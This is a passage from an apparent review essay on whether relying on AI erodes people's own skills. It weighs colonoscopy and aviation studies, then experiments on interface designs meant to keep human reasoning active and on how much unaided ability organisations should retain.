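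In November and December 2021, the centres installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a randomised trial of cancer screening, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues reviewed records from about three months on either side of the installation, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after it. Before the installation, doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

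That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 (p = 0.0089). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding something were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

The comparison resembles Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, but it uses the doctors' own earlier results in place of a group that never used AI. The results from days when the AI was on make it harder to interpret. On those days, doctors found something in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, though the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. If lost skill explains all of this, the doctors lost more in about three months than the AI could make up for. Alternatively, something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection throughout the later period,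 with or without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first reading, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because using AI may already have weakened the skills of the doctors in the unassisted groups. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

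### Objections to the Polish study

Patients in the later period were more often men (45.4%, compared with 38.0% in the earlier period), more often sedated, and younger (median age 59, compared with 62). Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men and more sedation should have raised detection. Younger patients should have lowered it, but the odds ratio, 0.70 before adjustment, barely changed after adjusting for the recorded differences.

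Unrecorded differences are more worrying. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the relevant examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and it may well have changed which patients were examined.

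Zhou also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal times. Doctors do most of the examination while pulling the camera back out, and someone who does this faster will probably find less, however skilled they are. She adds that detection was low throughout, averaging 25.7% across both periods. American doctors have a target of 35%, so the result may not apply to them.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, object that two other measures didn't fall significantly, which they find difficult to square with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the main measure (21%), though the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but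 they are so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

A better reason for caution is that five of the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the fall. The detection rate for these five, the women in the group, fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues say that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the fall was so uneven, but it would explain the overall fall only if the first three months were unusually good for everyone. The interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points is also probably too narrow as a guide to doctors in general, because it comes from a test that treats every patient as independent and the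 study had so few doctors.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it as *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argue, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if an organisation fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. But the study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else, and reallocation doesn't help a patient whose adenoma is missed when the AI is off.

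Another letter pointed out that the study hadn't counted sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these. They called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to the letters, and said the field now needed studies to determine whether the effect was real.

Such a study would need centres that never get the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that had 97 of them. Detection at these hospitals fell from 51.8% to 51.1% over the study period without any AI, while it rose by about 4 points at the 42 hospitals that received the devices. That 0.7-point fall is much smaller than the 6-point fall in the Polish study, but an average over 97 hospitals hides larger changes at individual ones, and the Polish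 study had only four centres. The American researchers measured what doctors found with the devices available, so their results don't show whether anyone lost skill.

### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

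| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, three did better after using the AI than before, and three did worse. The group's odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The trial therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

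Both results could be right, for several reasons. The AI gave Norway's experienced doctors no detectable help, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have detected a decline limited to the smallest ones. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If a hospital's AI breaks down for an afternoon, its doctors are in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors.

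A Japanese study doesn't fit the timing explanation very well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The same doctors worked with and without AI throughout, as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre had AI kept up a higher rate without it, and the others showed no significant change.

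Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. There was no comparison group that never used AI, so such an improvement could have hidden a loss of ability.

The Japanese patients may not have been comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more of the serious growths when working without AI, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. The team argues that these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the gap more likely reflects patient differences that the matching missed. If so, the same differences could have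 affected the study's main result.

Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, once they were working independently. Those trained with AI scored better on measures of quality. However, the study included only six doctors, and its results concern acquiring a skill rather than keeping it.

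### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand with only raw instrument data. The Flight Safety Foundation reproduced a table of the share of tasks in which they made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

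*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Margondai and colleagues also found weakened skills in diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

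The pattern extends beyond pilots. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than unused physical ones.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their careers, so a pilot who lost track of her position without the map did worse without the tool but may not have lost any ability. Pilots learn to navigate without such displays, but the researchers had no scores from that earlier period for comparison.

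Two other studies measured how well airline pilots fly by hand. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. If this holds in other jobs, a manager can't assume that someone with 25 years' experience who has spent the last two approving an AI's work can still do that work unaided.

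Haslbeck and Hoermann chose their pilots at random, which makes the sample more representative, but they didn't randomly assign how much each pilot practised. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do more of it. Both studies also seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found manual control intact in pilots who seldom practised. Differences in what the studies measured may explain this. A pilot can fly less smoothly than she used to without making a significant error, and differences of that size would be hard to detect among 16 people.

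### Lost skill or less effort?

Budzyń and colleagues called their finding deskilling, but their proposed explanation is mostly about effort. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when an AI was marking polyps. If the doctors kept that habit when the AI was off, they would find fewer adenomas even though they still knew what one looks like.

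As with missed contradictions, a prompted search could show whether doctors have lost the skill or are failing to use it. Doctors who missed adenomas in ordinary work but found them in recorded examinations when told how many to look for would still have the skill. They might only need a minimum inspection time, or a reminder that they are working without AI that day.

Each kind of study leaves a different set of explanations open:

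| Evidence | Did researchers have earlier unaided results for the same people? | Could different cases explain the result? | Could less effort explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in part | Yes, if a change in effort hid a change in skill |
| Casner and colleagues | No | Unlikely, in a simulator | Less likely, since pilots knew it was a test |
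| Ebbatson and colleagues; Haslbeck and Hoermann | No | Unlikely, on a set flying task | Less likely, for the same reason |

Loss of situation awareness doesn't explain the colonoscopy results well. The doctor steers the camera and watches the screen whether or not the AI is on, so she never has to take over a case she hasn't been following. Loss of awareness could matter more for pilots, since Margondai and colleagues report that automation increased mind-wandering in the cockpit.

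### From growths and glide paths to arguments

Looking for an adenoma is somewhat like looking for a contradiction in a case file. Most of what people see is normal, nobody tells them whether there is anything to find, and nothing alerts them when they miss something. If they became less careful, they would probably do worse at both tasks.

The scores aren't equivalent, though. Nobody knows how many of the Polish patients had an adenoma, so 22.4% isn't a hit rate. The study also didn't report false alarms, such as how often doctors removed something harmless, so we can't calculate d′. Doctors may just have become more reluctant to remove doubtful spots.

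Spotting an adenoma also takes different mental work from finding a contradiction or reconstructing a decision. An adenoma is visible in a single view, and an experienced doctor may recognise it at once. To notice that a letter recommends amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, she has to connect two facts that may be forty pages apart. To reconstruct the decision, she also has to know which facts it depends on. The colonoscopy studies didn't require doctors to do either.

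The pilots' weaker skills are closer to finding contradictions and reconstructing reasoning. Diagnosing a failed instrument can mean noticing that two readings contradict each other. Keeping track of position without a map means working out a location from speed, heading and time and updating it as they change, which is a simple kind of reconstruction. So the aviation evidence gives some reason to expect reasoning to fade sooner than routine skills. But pilots work from a few instruments with known rules, and nobody asked them to justify their conclusions to a person affected by them.

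Evidence from earlier tools is more encouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They suggest generative AI might be different because a calculator leaves people to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can do that as well as the arithmetic. This is still a hypothesis. Students in a maths class also usually have a teacher who makes them practise without the calculator.

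How much practice people lose may matter more than whether the task is visual or verbal. A doctor using AI during a colonoscopy still examines the whole bowel herself, and the AI only adds marks to the picture. An AI that reads the file and drafts the refusal does nearly all the work Dora would otherwise do, so her loss of skill could be larger than any in the Polish data. But Dora also follows arguments and catches people contradicting themselves outside work, whereas doctors get no practice at finding adenomas there. Everyday reasoning might maintain her general ability while her knowledge of how the grant rules fit together fades.

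## Which designs preserve people's own reasoning?

If people lose the ability to reason through lack of practice, an interface can help them keep it only by leaving some of the reasoning to them. Designers have tried making people judge a case before they see the AI's advice, weigh evidence without a recommendation, answer questions about their own argument, respond to critiques, read the AI's reasoning, or notice how much work they are handing over to the AI.

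Most experiments on these designs measured how accurate people were with the AI's help or how often they followed its wrong advice. If an AI flagged its low-confidence answers for Dora, she would do better on both measures, but she might learn nothing about the grant rules. Only the few experiments that later tested people without the AI give direct evidence of whether a design preserves reasoning.

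### Judging before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) started this line of work by testing *cognitive forcing functions*, features that stop people from accepting an AI's advice automatically. An interface might ask for the person's own answer first, show the advice only on request, or delay it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that these features reduced reliance on wrong advice, but that people performed no better overall than with an ordinary recommendation and explanation.

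Swaroop and colleagues' later results under time pressure point the same way on wrong advice: people who answered first followed less of it.

Trattner's study is a more direct test because it measured how well people later performed without AI. People who had to judge before seeing the AI's answer later did slightly worse alone than people who had seen the answer first. That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first preserves ability. Zhi and colleagues applied the same idea to a whole case by withholding the AI until late in the task.

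Even if an interface requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, someone in a hurry can click anything without thinking and wait for the advice.

### Weighing evidence for and against

Miller (2023) proposed a framework called Evaluative AI, in which the AI offers evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one, and the person chooses what to look at. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses could ask what supports each one and what counts against it. The aim is for her to reason from the evidence to a conclusion, instead of starting with the AI's conclusion and looking for support.

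Kornowicz tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four strangers, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the chance that each stranger earned more than the median income. The score was the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the stranger did earn more, 0 if not), averaged over the four strangers. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Afterwards, participants described how they had decided.

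| Help from the AI | Score | Seconds per case | Facts people mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 3.08 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.01 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.89 |
| Evidence on request (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 1.59 |

Evaluative AI had the lowest accuracy, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.154), and each person had only four cases. Only 57 of the 91 people using Evaluative AI opened the evidence in every round.

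The last column is more worrying for anyone who will have to give reasons. People without AI mentioned about twice as many facts as Evaluative AI users (p < 0.001). People with an AI could also mention the AI, so the count doesn't prove they understood less. Still, a design meant to make people reason from evidence should have done better.

According to Kornowicz, an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) instead found that evidence for and against each option improved decisions without slowing people down. Participants in that experiment sorted houses into three price bands using six facts, and the interface showed some of the evidence without a click. Either the task or the interface could explain the conflicting results. Kornowicz measured accuracy only while people had assistance, so the better evidence that withholding recommendations helps people learn is still Gajos and Mamykina's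 finding that people learned when an AI gave explanations and left the decision to them.

### Answering questions about their own argument

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that examines the person's reasons instead of presenting the AI's. Someone might predict that a house sold for more than $200,000 and give its large living area and its fireplaces as her reasons. The system calculates how confident a statistical model would be in her prediction if it knew only those two facts. It then adds or removes one fact at a time:

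change = P(her prediction, given her reasons and the new fact) − P(her prediction, given her reasons)

If the model's confidence in her prediction drops 15 points, from 60% with her two reasons to 45% when the poor kitchen is added, she has left out something that counts against her prediction. (These numbers are invented. The real system ignored changes of 4 points or less.) The system first asks how the kitchen would change her own confidence, and only then shows its estimate beside a figure from past sales. It also questions reasons that weaken her prediction and presents the best case for another price band, but it never shows the model's own prediction.

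These questions resemble those in Dora's test, so one might expect people to get better at answering them. Tian and colleagues had 402 people price 20 houses. Three groups priced five houses alone, ten with AI help and five more alone. The first group used a system called AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, the second got ordinary recommendations with explanations, and the third saw evidence for and against each price band. A fourth group never had AI.

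In the last five cases, improvement did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.31). Five cases are too few to rule out a useful effect, and the researchers suggest that the critical-thinking group may have been tired by then. But this was the experiment's only test of later unaided performance, and it provides no evidence that the questions helped.

The effect on reliance was clearer. When the model was wrong, people in the critical-thinking group ended up agreeing with it 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people who got recommendations. They also disagreed with it more often when it was right (28% compared with 20%). Some of this is unsurprising, because the critical-thinking group hadn't seen the model's prediction and so couldn't copy it.

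The model was right about eight of the ten assisted houses. Over those ten, people in the critical-thinking group matched about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions but also 0.63 fewer right ones, a poor tradeoff for accuracy. At those rates, the model would have to be wrong more than about 38% of the time for the tradeoff to improve accuracy. The group's overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from any other group's.

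In 2024, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested contrastive explanations, which also begin with the person's likely answer but explain in words why it is worse. These did improve later unaided performance. A percentage change in a model's confidence may be harder to learn from than a verbal explanation, though no experiment here has compared them.

### Responding to critiques

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) attached a short critique, called a *provocation*, to each of an AI's suggestions. For example, if the suggestion was to rank charities' grant applications by how specific they were, the provocation might be that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

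The researchers asked 24 people, nearly all experienced with spreadsheets, to shortlist either charities to fund or films for a family evening. Half saw critiques called provocations. From what people said while working and in interviews, the researchers concluded that provocations can prompt critical thinking. They also concluded that the effect depends on how urgent and important the task is, the person's expertise and responsibility, and whether the critique suggests anything they can act on.

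The quantitative evidence is weaker. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the typical overlap between two people's charity shortlists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For films it was 0.55 and 0.77. People with provocations may therefore have copied the AI less, but neither difference was significant, and each figure comes from only six people. Provocations also had no significant effect on questionnaire answers about reflection or trust. The tasks had no right answers, so more varied shortlists weren't necessarily better.

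No participant in this study worked without the AI afterwards. That matters more for provocations than for most designs, because a provocation supplies some of the objections for the person. A caseworker used to seeing a warning beside each weak suggestion might stop looking for weaknesses herself.

### Reading the AI's reasoning

Many AI systems now show some of the step-by-step text they generate before answering. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing this text helps people solve problems and judge how well they have done. The researchers gave 559 people in the US ten LSAT-style logic questions and required them to consult an AI on each one. The AI got five of the ten right. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw a short summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third group saw the full reasoning and had to press a button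 to reveal the answer, which gave them a chance to decide for themselves first.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries made people trust the AI more without making them more accurate. This is the experiment's cleanest comparison because both groups used GPT-5.

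People who saw the full reasoning did worse than the answer-only group by about half a standard deviation (p < 0.001), but the length of the reasoning may not be the cause. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but the models could still have differed in how clearly or persuasively they wrote.

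All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right, so the full-reasoning group, which scored lowest, overestimated most. Within each group, people's estimates had almost no relation to their scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10). People who said they planned and monitored their thinking when using AI tended to overestimate slightly more.

In the full-reasoning group, 35% of participants described the AI as their main source of answers, and one said they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% said they had worked out an answer and then compared it with the AI's, despite the button. Among participants given summaries, 27.5% described the AI as their main source and 29% said they had compared answers.

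The experiment showed that people can find a display of an AI's reasoning reassuring when it isn't helping them. It measured assisted accuracy and self-assessment, with no unaided group and no later test, so it can't show whether reading that reasoning teaches people to reason better alone.

Showing people an AI's reasoning may also lead them to make less use of knowledge the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and judge 40 invented candidates. For the first 20, people and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the last 20, people also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it. People decided on each candidate before and after seeing the AI's recommendation.

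In the second half, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw longer reasoning. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and 15.0 points with longer reasoning (p = 0.002).

Part of that gap may arise because people who saw the AI's reasoning were already slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI had the same information they did, so they had less to gain from the extra rating. Their higher agreement with the AI in the second half is harder to explain this way. It occurred even though everyone had first judged the candidate alone, so cognitive forcing didn't prevent it. If Dora learns on the phone that Ms Reid is fleeing violence, and the AI has only the file, a fluent explanation of why the file supports refusal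 could make Dora less likely to act on the call.

### Noticing how much they hand over

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) let people ask for as much help as they liked, but told some of them what they were doing. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK did ten practice problems on fractions, seeing the correct solution after each, and then six test problems without AI. During practice, most had a chatbot that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only if they explicitly asked.

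After each practice problem, people in the feedback groups read a short message that an AI had written from their chat logs. It described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It never told them to ask for less help. The researchers call this *metacognitive feedback*. Metacognition is how people monitor and direct their own thinking.

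They also tried rewarding people for relying less on AI, using points that weren't worth any money. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if she had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if she had asked for the whole answer.

| Group | Practice score | Share of problems where people asked for the answer | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
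| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis combined the two feedback groups and compared them with the two AI groups that got no feedback. When participants later worked without AI, the feedback groups averaged about 65.5% and the others about 60.0%, or roughly one extra correct answer for every three people. The odds of a correct answer were 1.51 times as high with feedback. This was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.030), but the 95% interval, from 0.98 to 2.33, just includes 1, which means no effect. The evidence that feedback reduced requests for answers is similarly borderline (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00).

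Feedback brought people's later scores close to those of people who had practised without AI. The group with feedback alone scored 2 points higher than the no-AI group, but the 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from roughly 5 points worse to 9 points better. That is too wide to show a gain, or to show that the groups were equivalent within 5 points. In Trattner's terms the result is unresolved, though it leans towards verification on loan.

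There may also have been little damage to prevent. The AI-only group scored 3 points lower than the no-AI group, but the difference wasn't significant (odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.42 to 1.51). Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas most of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask explicitly for a complete answer may have protected people. That safeguard would be very easy to add, but they didn't test it, since none of their groups had a chatbot that volunteered answers.

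Feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for complete answers repeatedly. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38%) as with AI alone (39%). But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it. Feedback didn't detectably improve people's predictions of their own test scores, so it may have worked more as a nudge than by improving self-knowledge.

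People in the reward-only group asked for help on about a quarter fewer problems than the AI-only group, but they did no better on the test and had the lowest average score of any group. An organisation that simply limits how often its staff use AI might likewise see no improvement in their unaided reasoning.

All this happened within one session, and the test came straight after the practice. People might read a message ten times in an hour but stop noticing it by the hundredth case. To be useful to Dora, feedback would also have to be about the parts of the job she must be able to do alone. It might show her that she had signed her last six refusals without opening a bank statement. Greengrass's BRACE would collect similar records.

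### Time, acceptance and staffing

People don't always like the designs that make them think, so a manager who chose software by staff satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one. Of the 102 people who compared AI-Assisted Critical Thinking with plain recommendations, 75 preferred the recommendations and 22 preferred the system's questions. Those who liked the questions said they felt more in control or thought harder. Others found them confusing, and one said the system "made me doubt my answers more". The group rated the work as more mentally demanding than people with recommendations did (3.9 against 3.3 out of 5). But people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment enjoyed using the AI more when they saw its reasoning, although seeing it didn't improve their scores.

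Metacognitive feedback seems easier to accept. People who received it rated their mental effort during practice at 7.2 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for those who had only the AI and 7.8 for those with the reward.

In Kornowicz's experiment, the groups that could see evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case than people without AI. A caseworker with 60 cases a day would lose 10 to 16 minutes at that rate, and real files take longer to weigh than 20 facts about a stranger. Tian and colleagues suggest that a system could question people's arguments only when the stakes, the uncertainty and the available time justify it, but they did not include this feature in their experiment. An office could also require the full exercise on a random sample of cases. This would keep some practice going in a fraction of the time, but the office would have to find out how much practice is enough.

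Asking questions after every step would be even harder when people supervise AI agents, which can take many actions before anyone looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make proposals for overseeing agents that cover staffing as well as design. Staffing matters because a supervisor with too much to watch will have no time to answer even a good question. The experiments above can't show whether these proposals would work, because participants did short tasks and never had to follow hours of an agent's work. To test a staffing proposal, a company could randomly assign some developers to supervise fewer agents for several months, then switch the agents off and see which developers could still find and fix a simple fault.

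## If the AI is usually better, how much unaided ability should an organisation keep?

Designs that keep people reasoning take up time, and so does practice without the AI. If the AI does the job better than the staff and rarely fails, an organisation may be spending that time on preserving a skill nobody needs. For example, few accountants can still use logarithm tables, and this doesn't make them worse at their jobs.

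Practising on real cases can also harm the people involved. Suppose an AI decides 95% of benefit claims correctly, while caseworkers working alone decide 80% correctly. If an office with 10,000 claims a year has its caseworkers decide a fifth of them without the AI, it will make about 300 extra mistakes a year.

People checking an AI's answers are not necessarily more accurate than the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o. The help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o would have done better alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports that physicians improved substantially with help from a model for rare diseases but did not match the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which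 clinicians with an AI diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, but not demonstrably better than the AI alone. GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer models probably strengthen this objection to human checking.

Practice also takes staff away from other work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. These figures can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking its findings. Either way, a hospital whose radiologists read more scans with no rise in deaths has little reason to slow down.

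### Outages and unfamiliar cases

One reason to keep some unaided ability is that the AI will sometimes be unavailable. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) distinguish an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). If an AI becomes more capable but no more reliable, people will have to stand in for it just as often. In their model, a firm that keeps workers involved gives up some output now but has skilled people when the AI fails.

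Practising on live claims can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose the benefits office loses its AI for 1% of its 10,000 claims, and practice keeps caseworkers at 80% accuracy when they would otherwise fall to 60%. Practice then prevents 20 mistakes on those 100 claims, but practising on live claims causes 300. The office would do better to practise on closed files, which takes time but harms no claimant. If the claims can wait until the AI is back, the office may not need the practice. A hospital pharmacist with a patient in intensive care can't wait, and one mistake there may matter more than 20 late payments.

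Cases outside the AI's range are harder to plan for, because the AI may keep giving confident answers. Somebody has to notice that a case is unusual before anyone can take over. A second AI can help spot such cases, but not if it relies on the same faulty reference material.

A firm acting in its own interest may also train the wrong people. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave keeps the least skilled most involved, because they have the most to learn. Once workers can move to employers who offer better training, the firm may instead focus on its most skilled people to attract and keep them.

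### What a person adds to a joint decision

People can also improve decisions while the AI is working, if they know something it doesn't. Kong and colleagues model how much. For a yes-or-no decision in which both answers are equally likely, and in which the person and the AI have entirely separate evidence, their model implies that

z(together)² = z(person)² + z(AI)²

where z converts accuracy into a position on the bell curve, as in the formula for d′. If a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the best they can do together is about 91.7%. So someone who uses the AI perfectly adds less than two points to what it would achieve alone.

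Kong and colleagues estimate that people in their data gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that weight, the person and AI in this example would together score about 88%, less than the AI alone, even though the person has useful information. If she doesn't realise that she and the AI share some evidence, she counts it twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. If the AI already has all her evidence, she can't do better than copy its answer.

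*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its question-answering experiment, people alone got little more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Someone who always knew which AI on the team to trust for each question would have got about three quarters. Teams of people and AIs got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so most of the gain over a randomly chosen AI seems to have come from people choosing well between AIs. A test of how well people answered alone would have missed this ability, which supports the objection.

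Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that a clinician's check helps only if she and the AI fail on different cases. They propose that before a hospital adopts an AI, its clinicians and the AI diagnose the same patients separately. In their invented example of 1,000 patients, the clinicians misdiagnose about 95, the AI about 75, and both about 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would misdiagnose only about 7. The clinicians correctly diagnose 90.5% of all patients but only 80% (60 of 75) of those the AI gets wrong. Their independent judgment could therefore correct at most 60 of the AI's errors.

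Seeing the AI's answer can reduce that number. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which physicians given wrong recommendations lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. An AI can also copy the clinician. In 58 cases sampled from Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first.

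Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if it and the clinicians are wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as would be expected by chance. This audit would be hard to pass. At the error rates in their example, an AI whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### How much of the decision is the person's?

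A person can sign every decision and influence almost none of them. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about her decisions that remains once we know what the system recommended:

responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision, Y is the system's recommendation, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Her responsibility is 0% if she always follows the system, because we can then predict her decision exactly from its recommendation, and 100% if her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations.

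Anna, Ben and Carl each scored 18 out of 20 with the same AI, but this measure gives them different levels of responsibility. Suppose the AI recommended "yes" ten times and "no" ten times, and each person overruled it equally often in both directions. Anna, who never overruled it, has a responsibility of 0%. Ben, who overruled it four times after working through every case, has 72%. Carl, who overruled it twice at random, has 47%. The measure shows how much someone affected the decisions, but not whether they used good judgment, so someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%.

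Douer and Meyer tested their model on 60 students who inspected imaginary factory items. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a system gave its own verdict. The researchers varied how well the students and the system could tell good items from bad:

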